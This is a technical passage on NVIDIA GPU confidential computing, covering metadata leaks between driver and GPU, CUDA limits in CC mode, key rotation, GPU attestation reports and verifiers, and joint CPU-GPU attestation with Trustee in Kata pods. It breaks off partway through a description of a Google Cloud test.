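After the first setup, all commands on this route are encrypted in shared memory and appear in plaintext only inside the GPU. The GPU also encrypts the completion signals it sends to the driver. An ordinary CUDA program may start its computations in a similar way, but the code for this is in the closed-source part of the driver.

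### What the host can still see

The driver has to protect many kinds of traffic separately, and some of its code is older than CC mode. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu and colleagues identified six data paths between the guest and the GPU and looked for weaknesses in each. They conclude in their conference slides that NVIDIA's design "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

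| Data path | What the researchers observed | What might follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents, but plaintext information about the queues | The host could follow the driver's activity, and perhaps reorder, repeat or skip commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Large transfers take longer than small ones | The host could estimate transfer sizes |
| Memory faults | Encrypted reports, but a visible counter of new ones | The host could notice that faults occur |
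| Unified Virtual Memory | Unprotected queue information and completion signals on the SEC2 channel | The host could point SEC2 at false commands, which the signature check should reject |
| Memory erasure | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals | The host could watch erasures or fake a completion signal |
| CUDA programs | Key retrieval and encryption calls only | Unknown, because the software is closed |

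The clearest leak is in the commands to the GSP. The driver sends these as remote procedure calls (RPCs), which are requests for the GSP to run a particular function. The researchers decoded 1,588 types of command inside the guest, then read the same shared memory from the hypervisor. The contents of each command were encrypted, but its sequence number, length and position in the queue were not. For longer commands, the length alone can reveal the type.

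The researchers showed that the host can read this information. They also argue that a host could reorder commands by changing the queue positions, but they don't report doing this. Such an attack might not achieve much, because if the GSP advances its IV with every message, as NVIDIA says of its encrypted channels in general, it should reject any command that arrives twice or out of order.

The timing result comes from 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) between the driver and the GSP over one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time because the overhead of the call outweighed the copying. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. A host that timed the calls might therefore be able to tell large transfers from small ones, but not read their contents. Even if every transfer had been 4,096 bytes, the total would have been only about 18 MB,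 so a model's weights must reach the GPU by another path.

A forged completion signal could cause the driver to treat memory as erased when the GPU hadn't erased it. The host still couldn't read that memory, because the firewall blocks its access. The danger would be to other programs in the same guest that later received the memory.

None of these results exposes model weights or prompts, but those travel mainly on the CUDA path, which the researchers could examine least. They found no leak there, though their evidence is too limited to rule one out. Even with perfect encryption, the host could see when data enters the staging buffer and roughly how much. For a chatbot, that could reveal when a user sends a question and how long the answer takes.

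The researchers recommend encrypting the queue information and hiding the differences in timing. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. They don't describe a response, and NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published one. NVIDIA may have fixed some of the problems since. The tests used driver versions 550 and 570 and an older VBIOS than NVIDIA's August 2025 release requires. The researchers had already seen NVIDIA introduce separate keys for memory erasure in later drivers.

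### What CUDA programs can't do

Most of the CUDA functions that fail in CC mode depend on the GPU having direct access to the guest's memory. On an ordinary system, a program can "pin" memory so that the operating system keeps it at a fixed physical address and the GPU can read it by DMA. In a confidential guest, private memory stays private when it is pinned, so the GPU can't reach it. NVIDIA explains several of the restrictions in its August 2025 release notes.

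| Operation | In CC mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning memory the program already has (`cudaHostRegister`) | Returns an error | The GPU can't access private memory |
| Allocating new pinned memory (`cudaMallocHost`) | Works, but more slowly | The driver moves the data in encrypted form |
| Letting the GPU wait for or write a value in such memory | Returns an error | The GPU would need direct access |
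| Copying between system memory and a CUDA array | Returns an error | The secure copy might also have to rearrange the data |
| Sharing memory with graphics software or other external resources | Returns an error | The resource is outside the TEE |
| Profiling with NVIDIA's Nsight tools | Blocked | Performance counters could reveal what a program does |

A CUDA array stores data in a layout that speeds up image processing, which is why many of the failing sample programs work with images. Language models mostly use ordinary linear memory, which NVIDIA supports copying in CC mode, including in two- and three-dimensional blocks.

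CUDA's Programmatic Dependent Launch lets a second computation begin before the first has finished, but in CC mode the two may run one after the other. The result is the same, but the program may run slower than expected. CC mode also limits how many CUDA contexts can exist at once, because the copy engines have a limited number of secure channels. A context holds one program's state on the GPU, so the limit affects pods that run many small processes. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which helps several processes use a GPU at the same time, doesn't work in CC mode.

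Developers who need a profiler can use the `devtools` mode, but only with a test model, because a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

One of these limits, the inaccurate timings from `cudaEventElapsedTime`, was a driver bug that NVIDIA fixed in version 595.91.07 (August 2026). The driver now waits until the timestamps are valid before reading them.

### Initialisation vectors and key rotation

AES-GCM is secure only if the sender never uses the same IV twice with the same key. The key and IV determine a pseudorandom stream S, and the ciphertext is C = P ⊕ S, where P is the plaintext and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. If two messages use the same stream, C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. An eavesdropper who knows one plaintext, such as a public model file, can calculate the other. Repeating an IV also helps an attacker forge authentication tags.

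To avoid this, the driver has to replace the key before the IVs run out. NVIDIA lists running out of IVs as a known issue that can crash an application, so the part of the 96-bit IV that counts messages must be much shorter than 96 bits. A full 96-bit counter would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages per second. Some of the remaining bits probably identify the channel. Channels on the same copy engine share a key but count their messages separately, so without an identifier two channels could use the same IV.

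A second reason to replace keys is that each use gives an eavesdropper slightly more ciphertext to analyze. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and after n blocks under one key, an attacker's advantage in telling the ciphertext from random data is roughly n²/2¹²⁹. One pebibyte (2⁵⁰ bytes) is 2⁴⁶ blocks, for an advantage of about 2⁻³⁷, or less than one in 100 billion. Recovering the data would be harder still. The risk is therefore small for most pods, but it grows with the square of the amount of data encrypted under one key.

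When NVIDIA first made confidential GPUs generally available, they did not support key rotation, and NVIDIA listed this as a known issue. By August 2025, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the software could rotate keys automatically, and users could change the policy. However, the release notes from that month exclude Blackwell GPUs and Protected PCIe on Hopper, so automatic rotation was available only for single Hopper GPUs.

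Without rotation, only restarting the virtual machine produces new keys, which in Kata means replacing the pod. Restarting the model server inside the pod isn't enough, because `nvidia-persistenced` keeps the old session open by design. Operators who run long-lived model servers on Blackwell can schedule regular pod replacements. Each replacement also repeats attestation.

### Trusted I/O

The staging buffer exists because SEV-SNP and TDX don't let any device access private memory. Trusted I/O would change this rule for devices that have proved their identity and state. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. Both rely on SPDM and two further standards:

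- IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe packets in hardware at both ends of the connection.
- TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls how a guest accepts a device, uses it and gives it up.

Gu and colleagues describe how a guest would receive a GPU this way.

1. The host assigns the GPU to the guest and contacts a security component in the GPU over SPDM.
2. A trusted component on the CPU's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements against its policy.
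3. The trusted component passes the evidence to the guest, which decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If the guest accepts, the IOMMU lets the GPU access that guest's private memory, and IDE protects the traffic on the bus.

On Intel processors, the TDX module would control address translation for these accesses, and a bit in each packet would mark trusted traffic. On AMD processors, the IOMMU would keep a table of each device's security attributes.

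Trusted I/O would be faster because the CPU would no longer encrypt data in software or copy it into a staging buffer. It should also close most of the leaks in the study, which arose because NVIDIA's developers had to decide, structure by structure, what to encrypt in shared memory. With trusted I/O, the driver could keep its command queues in private memory, where the host can't read or change them. Some CUDA restrictions, such as the one on pinned memory, could also disappear.

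Trusted I/O would require the guest to trust the GPU more. Currently, a GPU with compromised firmware can reach only the guest's shared pages, although it can also misuse any data the guest sends it. With trusted I/O, it could also read the guest's private memory.

Trusted I/O requires that the CPU and the GPU both implement it and that any PCIe switch between them let encrypted traffic through. Among NVIDIA's GPUs, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it only for Blackwell, so the H100 and H200 will probably always need the staging buffer. They describe it in one passage as available with the right firmware and driver, and in another as a future option. The later releases support the second description.

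Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and its developers planned further parts for later versions. NVIDIA's driver lagged behind the hardware. Gu and colleagues report that, according to its release notes, version 590 still limited both Hopper and Blackwell to staging buffers. In its notes for the August 2026 driver, NVIDIA still refers to "bounce-buffer CC modes" and doesn't list trusted I/O among the changes.

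In late 2026, a confidential Kata pod still has to use the staging buffer, even with a Blackwell GPU, because the guest kernel and the minimum host kernel in version 1.0.0 of NVIDIA's reference architecture both predate Linux 6.19. The newer Ubuntu host in the draft for version 1.1.0 should bring a newer host kernel, but the guest kernel, QEMU and the Kata runtime would also need to support bypassing the buffer.

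## How a GPU proves its identity and firmware

The SPDM session gives the guest an encrypted connection to a GPU. Before the guest sends a model over that connection, the model's owner needs to know that NVIDIA made the GPU and that the GPU is running approved firmware with the right settings. As evidence, the GPU provides a signed attestation report and certificates for the signing key. A verifier checks this evidence against values NVIDIA publishes. The verifier can run in the guest, on the owner's server or in NVIDIA's cloud.

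### Keys and certificates

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each GPU, and nobody can change it afterwards. Gu and colleagues, who examined attestation on the H100, conclude that only the SEC2 processor can read the key, so neither the host nor the guest's driver can access it.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. It derives this key from a fused secret and measurements of some of its firmware, so changing that firmware changes the key. The GPU signs a certificate for the attestation key with its device identity key. The certificate contains an identifier for the measured firmware, and this identifier has to match the report. An attacker who stole the attestation key through a flaw in old firmware couldn't use it to fake a report about a newer version, because the certificate would still identify the old firmware.

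The verifier needs five certificates to connect the report to NVIDIA.

| Certificate | What it certifies | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key | The GPU, with its device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | The device identity key | NVIDIA's provisioning authority | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The provisioning authority | NVIDIA's authority for the GPU model | The guest's driver |
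| Model | The authority for the GPU model | NVIDIA's root authority | The guest's driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | Itself | The verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could create a fake root authority and a chain of false certificates below it.

### What the report contains

The verifier starts by generating a nonce, a random 32-byte number. Software in the guest gives the nonce to the driver, which requests signed measurements from the GPU. The resulting report is a standard SPDM message, and it contains:

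- the verifier's nonce
- 64 measurement records, each with a format, a size and a hash of one component or setting
- a block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions
- a signature made with the attestation key

The measurements cover the GPU's VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*.

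NVIDIA publishes the expected values in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs). Each driver version and each VBIOS version has its own RIM, with a name such as `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* describes the public web service for listing and downloading them.

### Checking the report

1. The verifier checks the signatures in the certificate chain, up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.
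2. It queries NVIDIA's revocation service to find out whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of the certificates. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).
3. It checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate.
4. It compares the nonce in the report with the one it generated. An old report would contain a different nonce.
5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads the manifest for each.
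6. It checks the format, signature and certificates of both manifests, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any of those certificates.
7. It compares the measurement records in the report with the values in the manifests.

The two manifests cover different records. If both contain an active value for the same record, verification fails because it would be unclear which value applies. A single mismatch in the last step also makes the overall result negative.

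### A report with one wrong measurement

A user of Google's cloud encountered such a failure on a confidential virtual machine with TDX and one H100. In lripoll96 (2026), *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, the main part of the verifier's output is this, with the hashes shortened here:

```
"measres": "fail"
"index": 9
"goldenValue":  "4b3ed0f8..."
"runtimeValue": "c80a9b62..."
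```

The golden value comes from NVIDIA's manifest and the runtime value from the GPU. The report's signature and nonce were correct, the certificates were valid, and both manifests matched the installed versions. Only record 9 differed. Because both values are 48-byte hashes, the mismatch shows that something changed but not what or how much.

The same two values appeared on 19 February and 2 March 2026, which makes random corruption unlikely. The failure occurred after the virtual machine rebooted. Further reboots didn't fix it, but stopping the machine completely and starting it again did, so some state in the GPU may survive a reboot but not a full stop. The user asked what record 9 measures, but outsiders can't look this up because NVIDIA's manifests give the records only generic names.

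After a mismatch, NVIDIA advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and repeat the attestation. If attestation fails again, they should stop using the GPU and report the problem to the machine's owner. On a Kata node, an administrator can reset the GPU from the host. The Google user couldn't reset the GPU from inside the virtual machine.

A harmless repair can also cause a mismatch. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels by programming fuses, and the attestation report includes measurements of those fuses. NVIDIA explains in an advisory that attestation of a repaired GPU can fail with drivers older than 550.127.05, although the GPU works normally. Updating the driver fixes this.

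The workload's owner shouldn't accept a mismatch just because the operator blames a repair. A dishonest operator could say the same about altered firmware, and the owner can't tell from the hashes which is the cause. If it is a repair, the GPU will pass with a newer driver.

### Development mode and old firmware

A report from a GPU in `devtools` mode can have a valid signature because the GPU is genuine, but NVIDIA lists this mode as a possible cause of a mismatch with the manifests. The verifier's result also includes a `dbgstat` field, which shows whether the GPU's debugging facilities are enabled. A policy for releasing secrets can require `dbgstat` to be `disabled`.

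Old firmware is harder to exclude, because the verifier doesn't look for the newest version. It uses the manifest for whichever version the GPU reports, so an outdated VBIOS can pass. Three things can stop it:

- **No manifest.** If NVIDIA hasn't published a manifest for that version, the verifier has no values to compare and rejects the GPU.
- **A revoked or expired certificate.** NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind a manifest when it no longer considers the firmware usable.
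- **The owner's policy.** The owner can list the versions they accept, even if NVIDIA still accepts others.

NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, a form of revocation it can later reverse. The result then contains a warning. NVIDIA's software has an option to accept certificates on hold, so an owner who relies on someone else's verifier needs to know whether that option is on.

A policy should list approved VBIOS versions separately for each GPU model, because their numbers aren't comparable.

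### Local verifier or NRAS

NVIDIA offers two ways to carry out these checks. The local verifier is a program that the user runs. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) does the same work in NVIDIA's cloud and returns a signed result.

| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the comparison runs | On a machine the user chooses | In NVIDIA's cloud |
| What the user's software must reach | NVIDIA's manifest and revocation services | NRAS |
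| What the user sends to NVIDIA | Requests for manifests and certificate status | The GPU's evidence |
| Whom the user trusts | NVIDIA's published data and whoever runs the verifier | NVIDIA's published data and NVIDIA's cloud service |
| How a third party can check the result | By trusting the machine that ran the verifier | By checking NVIDIA's signature |

NVIDIA labels remote verification the more secure choice in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. This is reasonable if the alternative is a verifier inside the guest, because a modified guest could just report success, but less convincing if the owner runs the local verifier on their own server. The GPU signs the evidence, so the guest can't alter it on the way, and the owner doesn't have to trust NVIDIA's cloud to do the comparison correctly.

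NRAS may itself run in a TEE. Its error codes include a failure to contact an "enclave" and a failure to fetch an attestation document from Nitro, Amazon's technology for isolated virtual machines. A TEE would limit what the cloud's administrators could change, but NVIDIA would still choose the software.

Even when a GPU is verified locally, NVIDIA can see that someone is checking it. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, a revocation query contains an identifier for the certificate being checked, and a device identity certificate belongs to a single GPU. NVIDIA's licence terms also allow it to collect IP addresses and the certificates that identify a customer's GPU.

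Both methods normally need a network connection whenever a pod starts. In a request on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a user complains that calling NRAS at every start adds delay and makes pods depend on the service being available. The user also found no recommended schedule for refreshing local copies of the manifests and revocation data.

For sites that restrict network access, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, software that stores attestation data on the customer's premises. Access to the software requires an agreement with NVIDIA. Any such cache can delay the verifier in learning that a certificate has been revoked. The verifier can normally include a fresh nonce in its revocation query to prove that the response is new, but a stored response can't contain a nonce chosen later. The owner has to decide how old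 a response may be, and the host shouldn't control the cache.

Production use of either method requires a paid licence, because NVIDIA (2026) includes the manifest and revocation services in the licensed product along with NRAS. Licence holders get a service-level agreement for NRAS and the other services. An operator that caches NVIDIA's data for customers must publish how often it updates the cache, tell customers promptly about revocations, and let them use NVIDIA's services directly.

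NVIDIA's *Releases* (2026) gives 15 September 2026 as the end of support for its Python attestation tools, including the older local verifier. Their replacements are a C++ library and the command-line program `nvattest`, which can also verify evidence locally.

### What a result token contains

NRAS returns its result as a JSON Web Token, a signed text document that other programs can check with NVIDIA's public key. The current format, version 3, has an overall result and a separate set of claims for each GPU. The signed part includes a SHA-256 hash of each set, so if someone changes a GPU's claims, they no longer match the hash.

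Intel (2026) gives a sample token for Blackwell GPUs in the documentation of Trust Authority, its own attestation service. These are some of its fields, with their meanings from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*:

| Claim | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | `true` | The overall result for all GPUs in the request |
| `eat_nonce` | `dfd20f0d...` | The nonce used for this attestation |
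| `hwmodel` | `GB100` | The GPU's hardware model |
| `ueid` | A long number | The identifier of this GPU |
| `measres` | `success` | Whether the measurements match the manifests |
| `secboot` | `true` | Whether secure boot is enabled |
| `dbgstat` | `disabled` | Whether debugging facilities are enabled |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | `590.48.01` | The driver version |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | `97.00.D9.00.35` | The VBIOS version |

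Other claims record the individual checks, such as whether the nonce matched and whether the verifier could fetch each manifest. The recipient still has to compare `eat_nonce` with the nonce it issued, because otherwise an attacker could present a genuine token from an earlier attestation.

Policies have to be written for the token's version. Version 2 reports the state of each certificate chain only as true or false, while version 3 includes expiry dates, revocation status and the reason for any revocation. The value for matching measurements is `success` in version 3 but `comparison-successful` in the oldest NRAS format.

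An installation that passes attestation today can fail later, even if nobody has changed it, because the certificates for its VBIOS and driver manifests expire. In Intel's sample, those certificates expire in October and December 2027, while the GPU's own certificates run until the end of 9999. When a manifest's certificate expires, NVIDIA advises users to update to a version with a valid one.

### What the report doesn't show

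The GPU's attestation report contains a nonce and measurements of the GPU, but it doesn't identify the guest virtual machine using the GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) describes how the TEE.fail attack exploits this. The attacker obtains a valid report from a GPU they control and presents it as evidence for another system. A valid report therefore proves only that a suitable GPU exists somewhere, and the owner needs the CPU's evidence to connect that GPU to a particular guest.

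The report also doesn't show what code the guest or the GPU is running for the user. Despite its name, the driver manifest covers only the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the kernel driver. The person who started the forum thread on driver measurements had compiled and loaded a modified kernel module, and the GPU still passed attestation. In a Kata pod, only the CPU's launch measurement covers the driver. The GPU's report also leaves out CUDA programs and model weights, so a genuine GPU can run a malicious program.

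Finally, the report describes the GPU only at the time of the request. A later change of mode would end the encrypted session, but if NVIDIA discovers a firmware flaw and revokes a manifest while a pod is running, the pod keeps its GPU and any keys it has received. An owner who wants to react to new revocations has to repeat the attestation or replace long-running pods regularly.

### Dependence on NVIDIA

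NVIDIA manufactures the GPU, certifies its identity key and publishes the reference values. If the owner uses NRAS, NVIDIA also decides whether the evidence passes. The owner can use a different verifier for that decision, but can't replace NVIDIA in its other roles.

Intel runs Trust Authority, but by default the service forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's NRAS and puts the result into its own token. If NRAS is unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which removes the call to NRAS but still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data. Trustee also uses NRAS by default but has a second way to verify GPU evidence.

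Some tools collect evidence independently but still rely on NVIDIA to verify it. *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch* introduces an open-source library that collects reports from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and sends them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) for verification.

An independent verifier can catch an error or a false result from NRAS because it performs the comparison itself. It can't independently check the reference values, because NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed and outsiders can't build it from source to calculate the expected hashes. They can confirm that a GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA approved, but not that this firmware is free of flaws or hidden functions. If someone stole the keys NVIDIA uses to sign GPU identities and manifests, every verifier that relied on them could accept a fake GPU.

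GPU availability also depends on NVIDIA publishing firmware manifests. In the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer points to an H200 VBIOS version that had no file in the manifest service. A genuine, unaltered GPU with that firmware could still fail verification until NVIDIA published the manifest or the operator installed another version.

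## Joint CPU and GPU attestation at pod start

The holder of a model key has to check both the GPU's report and the CPU's launch measurement before releasing the key, because the report doesn't identify the guest using the GPU and the measurement doesn't cover the GPU. In a Kata pod, the guest sends evidence about both chips to Trustee in a single exchange, which Kata's developers call composite attestation.

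### What triggers attestation

A guest attests itself only when something inside it requests a secret from Trustee. NVIDIA's *Attestation* lists four features that lead to such a request: encrypted container images, private image registries, sealed secrets (settings that reach the pod encrypted), and programs that request a secret directly.

The `agent.aa_kbc_params` option on the guest kernel's command line contains the address of Trustee's Key Broker Service (KBS) but doesn't start an exchange on its own. A second option, `agent.image_registry_auth`, names a registry credential that the guest should get from the KBS. According to Kata Containers, setting this second option is enough to trigger attestation, because the guest requests the credential at boot whichever image the pod uses.

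A pod that requests no secret skips attestation. If its image is public and contains an unencrypted model, the pod can start and serve users on a server that nobody has checked. Naming a confidential runtime class in the pod's definition doesn't prevent this, because the host reads the definition and can ignore it. An owner who has nothing secret in the image but wants to protect users' data can force attestation by keeping the pod's network key in Trustee.

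### From request to secret

Red Hat describes the attestation exchange for a pod with one GPU on OpenShift. Trustee has three services. The KBS receives requests from guests, the Attestation Service checks the guests' evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service stores the values that the owner expects.

Suppose the guest needs a private registry's credential, which the owner has stored as `default/credentials/nvcr` (a group, a type and a name).

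1. The guest's Confidential Data Hub needs the credential and calls the attestation agent.
2. The agent contacts the KBS at `/kbs/v0/auth` and names the type of CPU TEE.
3. The KBS returns a challenge with a nonce, along with a cookie that identifies the session.
4. The agent generates a temporary key pair and collects evidence from the GPU.
5. The agent hashes the nonce, the public key and the GPU evidence, and requests a signed CPU report that contains the hash.
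6. The agent sends all the evidence to the KBS at `/kbs/v0/attest`.
7. The KBS forwards it to the Attestation Service, which checks the CPU evidence itself and sends the GPU evidence to NRAS.
8. The Attestation Service applies the owner's attestation policies and issues a signed token with the results.
9. The Confidential Data Hub requests the credential, using the session cookie.
10. The KBS applies the resource policy to the token. If the guest passes, the KBS returns the credential in encrypted form.

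The guest can then log in to the registry and download the image. Trustee's protocol specification, *KBS Attestation Protocol*, defines the fields of each message.

| Message | Main fields | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `version`, `tee` | The protocol version and the CPU TEE, such as `tdx` or `snp` |
| Challenge | `nonce` | A value that the guest has to include in its evidence |
| Attestation | `runtime-data` | The nonce and the guest's temporary public key, `tee-pubkey` |
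| | `tee-evidence` | The CPU's report as `primary_evidence` and the GPU's as `additional_evidence` |
| | `init-data` (optional) | Configuration for this pod |
| Result | `token` | The signed results |
| Resource response | `ciphertext`, `encrypted_key`, `iv`, `tag` | The encrypted secret and what the guest needs to decrypt it |

A pod often needs several secrets in a row, such as a registry credential, an image key and a model key. With the cookie, the guest can fetch them all after attesting once. For longer sessions, it can present the token instead, which other services can also accept as proof of attestation.

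The KBS returns error 401 when the guest has no valid session or token, 403 when the guest isn't allowed to have the secret it requested, and 404 when the secret doesn't exist. A pod that fails with 403 has reached Trustee, so the administrator should check the evidence and the policies before the network.

### How the nonce and the guest's key enter the evidence

The guest connects to the KBS over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and lets the guest check the KBS's identity. But HTTPS doesn't prove to the KBS that the client is inside a confidential guest. The temporary key pair provides that proof because the private key stays in the guest's encrypted memory and the CPU's signed report contains a hash that covers the public key.

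This hash goes into the report's 64-byte field. *Trustee Design Principles* gives the order for a guest with several devices: the guest collects evidence from all the others first, and then includes a hash of it in the CPU's report. Together with the protocol's rule for the nonce and the key, this gives:

report data = H(nonce, guest's public key, GPU evidence)

Trustee recomputes the hash from the message it received and compares the two. If the host replays an old message, the nonce is wrong. If the host replaces the public key with its own, or the GPU's report with another, the hashes don't match. The host can't change the original hash to match because the CPU has signed it.

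To send a secret, the KBS encrypts it with a new symmetric key and encrypts that key with the guest's public key. A host that stole the session cookie could request the same secret but would receive a copy that only the guest can decrypt.

The GPU's report also needs a nonce, and the protocol doesn't specify how the guest chooses it. A SHA-256 hash of the KBS's nonce would be a natural choice, because it has the 32-byte length the GPU accepts. Trustee could then check for itself that the GPU's report is new. If the guest picked the GPU's nonce at random, Trustee would have to rely on the measured guest software to request a new report.

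The optional `init-data` field lets pods with different settings share one guest image. In Red Hat's example, the user adds the settings to the pod's definition as an annotation, and the CPU's evidence contains a hash of the settings. The host can read the annotation and can also change it, but if it does change it, the hash no longer matches the owner's reference value.

### How Trustee decides

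Trustee uses an attestation policy to compare the evidence with reference values and grade it. The resource policy then uses those grades to decide whether a guest may have a particular secret. *Trustee Design Principles* explains that this separation keeps hardware details out of the resource policy, whose inputs are the secret's path and the token. An owner can therefore set less strict conditions for releasing a registry credential than for releasing a model key.

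On OpenShift, an administrator can create a Trustee configuration with the `Restricted` profile. Red Hat's operator then generates the KBS settings, separate attestation policies for the CPU and GPU, an empty list of reference values, and a resource policy.

The default CPU policy needs reference values, so the owner has to supply them before any pod can pass. Red Hat's tool `veritas` calculates these values. Its inputs include the type of CPU TEE, the OpenShift version, the `init-data` file, the kernel command line and the processor features the guest may use. The default GPU policy needs no reference values from the owner, because NRAS does the comparison.

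The policies express their grades in AR4SI, a format with eight categories. A value from 2 to 31 is "affirming", meaning that the verifier considers that aspect trustworthy. Red Hat's example, a pod on a TDX server, received these grades:

| Category | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2 | 2 |
| Configuration | 2 | 3 |
| Executables | 4 | 3 |
| Instance identity | 0 | 0 |
| File system | 0 | 0 |
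| Three other categories | 0 | 0 |
| Overall status | affirming | affirming |

Red Hat writes that the default resource policy requires every category to be affirming, but five of the eight values in its successful example are 0. In AR4SI, 0 means that the verifier makes no claim, so the overall status evidently ignores those categories. Instance identity is one of them, so the policy accepted a genuine CPU and a genuine GPU without checking whether they belonged to a known server.

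A simplified resource policy that requires both chips to pass could look like this in Rego, the language of Trustee's policy engine:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.submods.cpu0["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    input.submods.gpu0["ear.status"] == "affirming"
}
```

The policy should name the GPU, because a rule that only requires every device in the token to pass also accepts a guest without a GPU.

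Owners can test a new Trustee installation from an ordinary computer. NVIDIA suggests requesting a secret with `kbs-client`, which submits fake test evidence. Trustee should refuse with the error `PolicyDeny`. That refusal confirms that the services can reach each other and that the policy blocks an obvious fake, but the owner still has to test refusals on real hardware, for example with CC mode turned off.

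Trustee has to run where the host's administrators can't control it. Kata's developers install it in the same cluster as the GPU pods for their automated tests, but in production this would let the attacker read the secrets directly from Trustee. The KBS accepts policy changes only from users who sign them with an approved private key. This protects against outsiders on the network but not against someone who controls the machine running Trustee.

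### The ready state

A GPU in CC mode accepts no CUDA work until software in the guest switches it to the ready state. In a pod that requests a secret, the attestation agent does this as part of composite attestation. In a pod that requests no secret, the GPU must be made ready another way. Kata's simple test pod sets the kernel option `nvrc.smi.srs=1` so that NVRC does this at boot.

Anyone who can edit the pod's definition can add `nvrc.smi.srs=1` to the kernel command line, but the CPU's evidence covers the whole command line. If the host adds this option to a pod that needs a secret, Trustee should therefore refuse to release the secret unless the owner has approved the setting.

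If a pod requests no secret, nobody compares the measurement with a reference value, so the host can add the option and the pod still runs normally on an unchecked GPU.

The ready state also doesn't prove that anyone has checked the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe it as a setting that the user can choose to enable after the checks succeed. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of H100 GPUs on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, notes that the GPU's attestation report doesn't include the state. A modified guest could therefore make its GPU ready without contacting a verifier, and a remote party couldn't tell from the GPU's evidence.

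Kata's documentation doesn't specify whether the attestation agent waits for Trustee's decision before it makes the GPU ready. The order matters little to the owner of an encrypted model, because a guest that Trustee rejects may have a working GPU but doesn't get the key to decrypt the model. The owner can rely on this safeguard because the host doesn't control Trustee's decision. The ready state still helps catch mistakes, since a program that tries to use a GPU before it is ready fails with an error instead of processing data.

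### The earlier design

NVIDIA's technology preview relied only on the GPU's ready state. A start-up hook in the guest ran the local verifier, which made the GPU ready after a successful check, but the result never left the guest. A host could have replaced the guest's initial RAM disk with one that made the GPU ready without running the verifier, and the model's owner wouldn't have known.

In the preview, NVIDIA told administrators to check the GPU's state by opening a shell in the guest from the host with `kata-runtime exec`. The host could also use that shell to read the model. In the current design, the Kata agent's policy can block such access, and the owner can see the attestation result without entering the guest.

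### Two valid reports from two machines

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report don't have to come from the same server. An attacker might run a confidential guest on a server with an unprotected GPU and obtain a valid report from a protected GPU elsewhere. If Trustee accepted the pair, the model could be loaded onto the unprotected GPU.

The hash in the CPU's report prevents the host from combining the two reports on their way to Trustee. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a similar design for a network of independent GPU owners, in which the guest places the GPU's attestation and details about the server in the user data of the TDX report. But the hash shows only that the guest submitted this GPU report, which a dishonest guest could have received over the network.

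The launch measurement closes this gap because it covers the driver and the attestation agent. The genuine guest image collects evidence only from the GPU attached to it, and an image that accepted reports from elsewhere would have a different measurement. CENSUS also advises owners to verify the driver through the CPU's attestation because a malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session.

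Even if the guest is trustworthy, a malicious host could attach a fake GPU that forwards all messages to a genuine GPU in another server. The driver would then set up its SPDM session with the genuine GPU, so the fake one would receive only ciphertext. The model would still be loaded into protected memory, but that memory might be in a different building.

To read the model, an imitation GPU would have to agree on its own keys with the driver and forward only the attestation request to a real GPU. The driver can prevent this by making sure that the GPU that signs the report is also the one at the other end of the encrypted session. This protection depends on the driver's code, which the owner can trust only because the CPU has measured it.

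*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), a first draft by engineers at Microsoft and NVIDIA, proposes a standard format for such combined evidence. One component, such as the server's own security chip, would sign a single token containing hashes of the evidence from all the other devices. The token would help protect against relayed reports if that chip could also establish which devices were physically in the server. Trustee doesn't depend on the proposal.

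### A test on Google Cloud

In early 2025, CENSUS tried joint attestation on Google Cloud confidential virtual machines with Intel TDX and an H100, but without Kata. Intel's composite attestation service didn't work there at the time because of compatibility problems, so the engineers linked the CPU and GPU attestations themselves.

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the guest.
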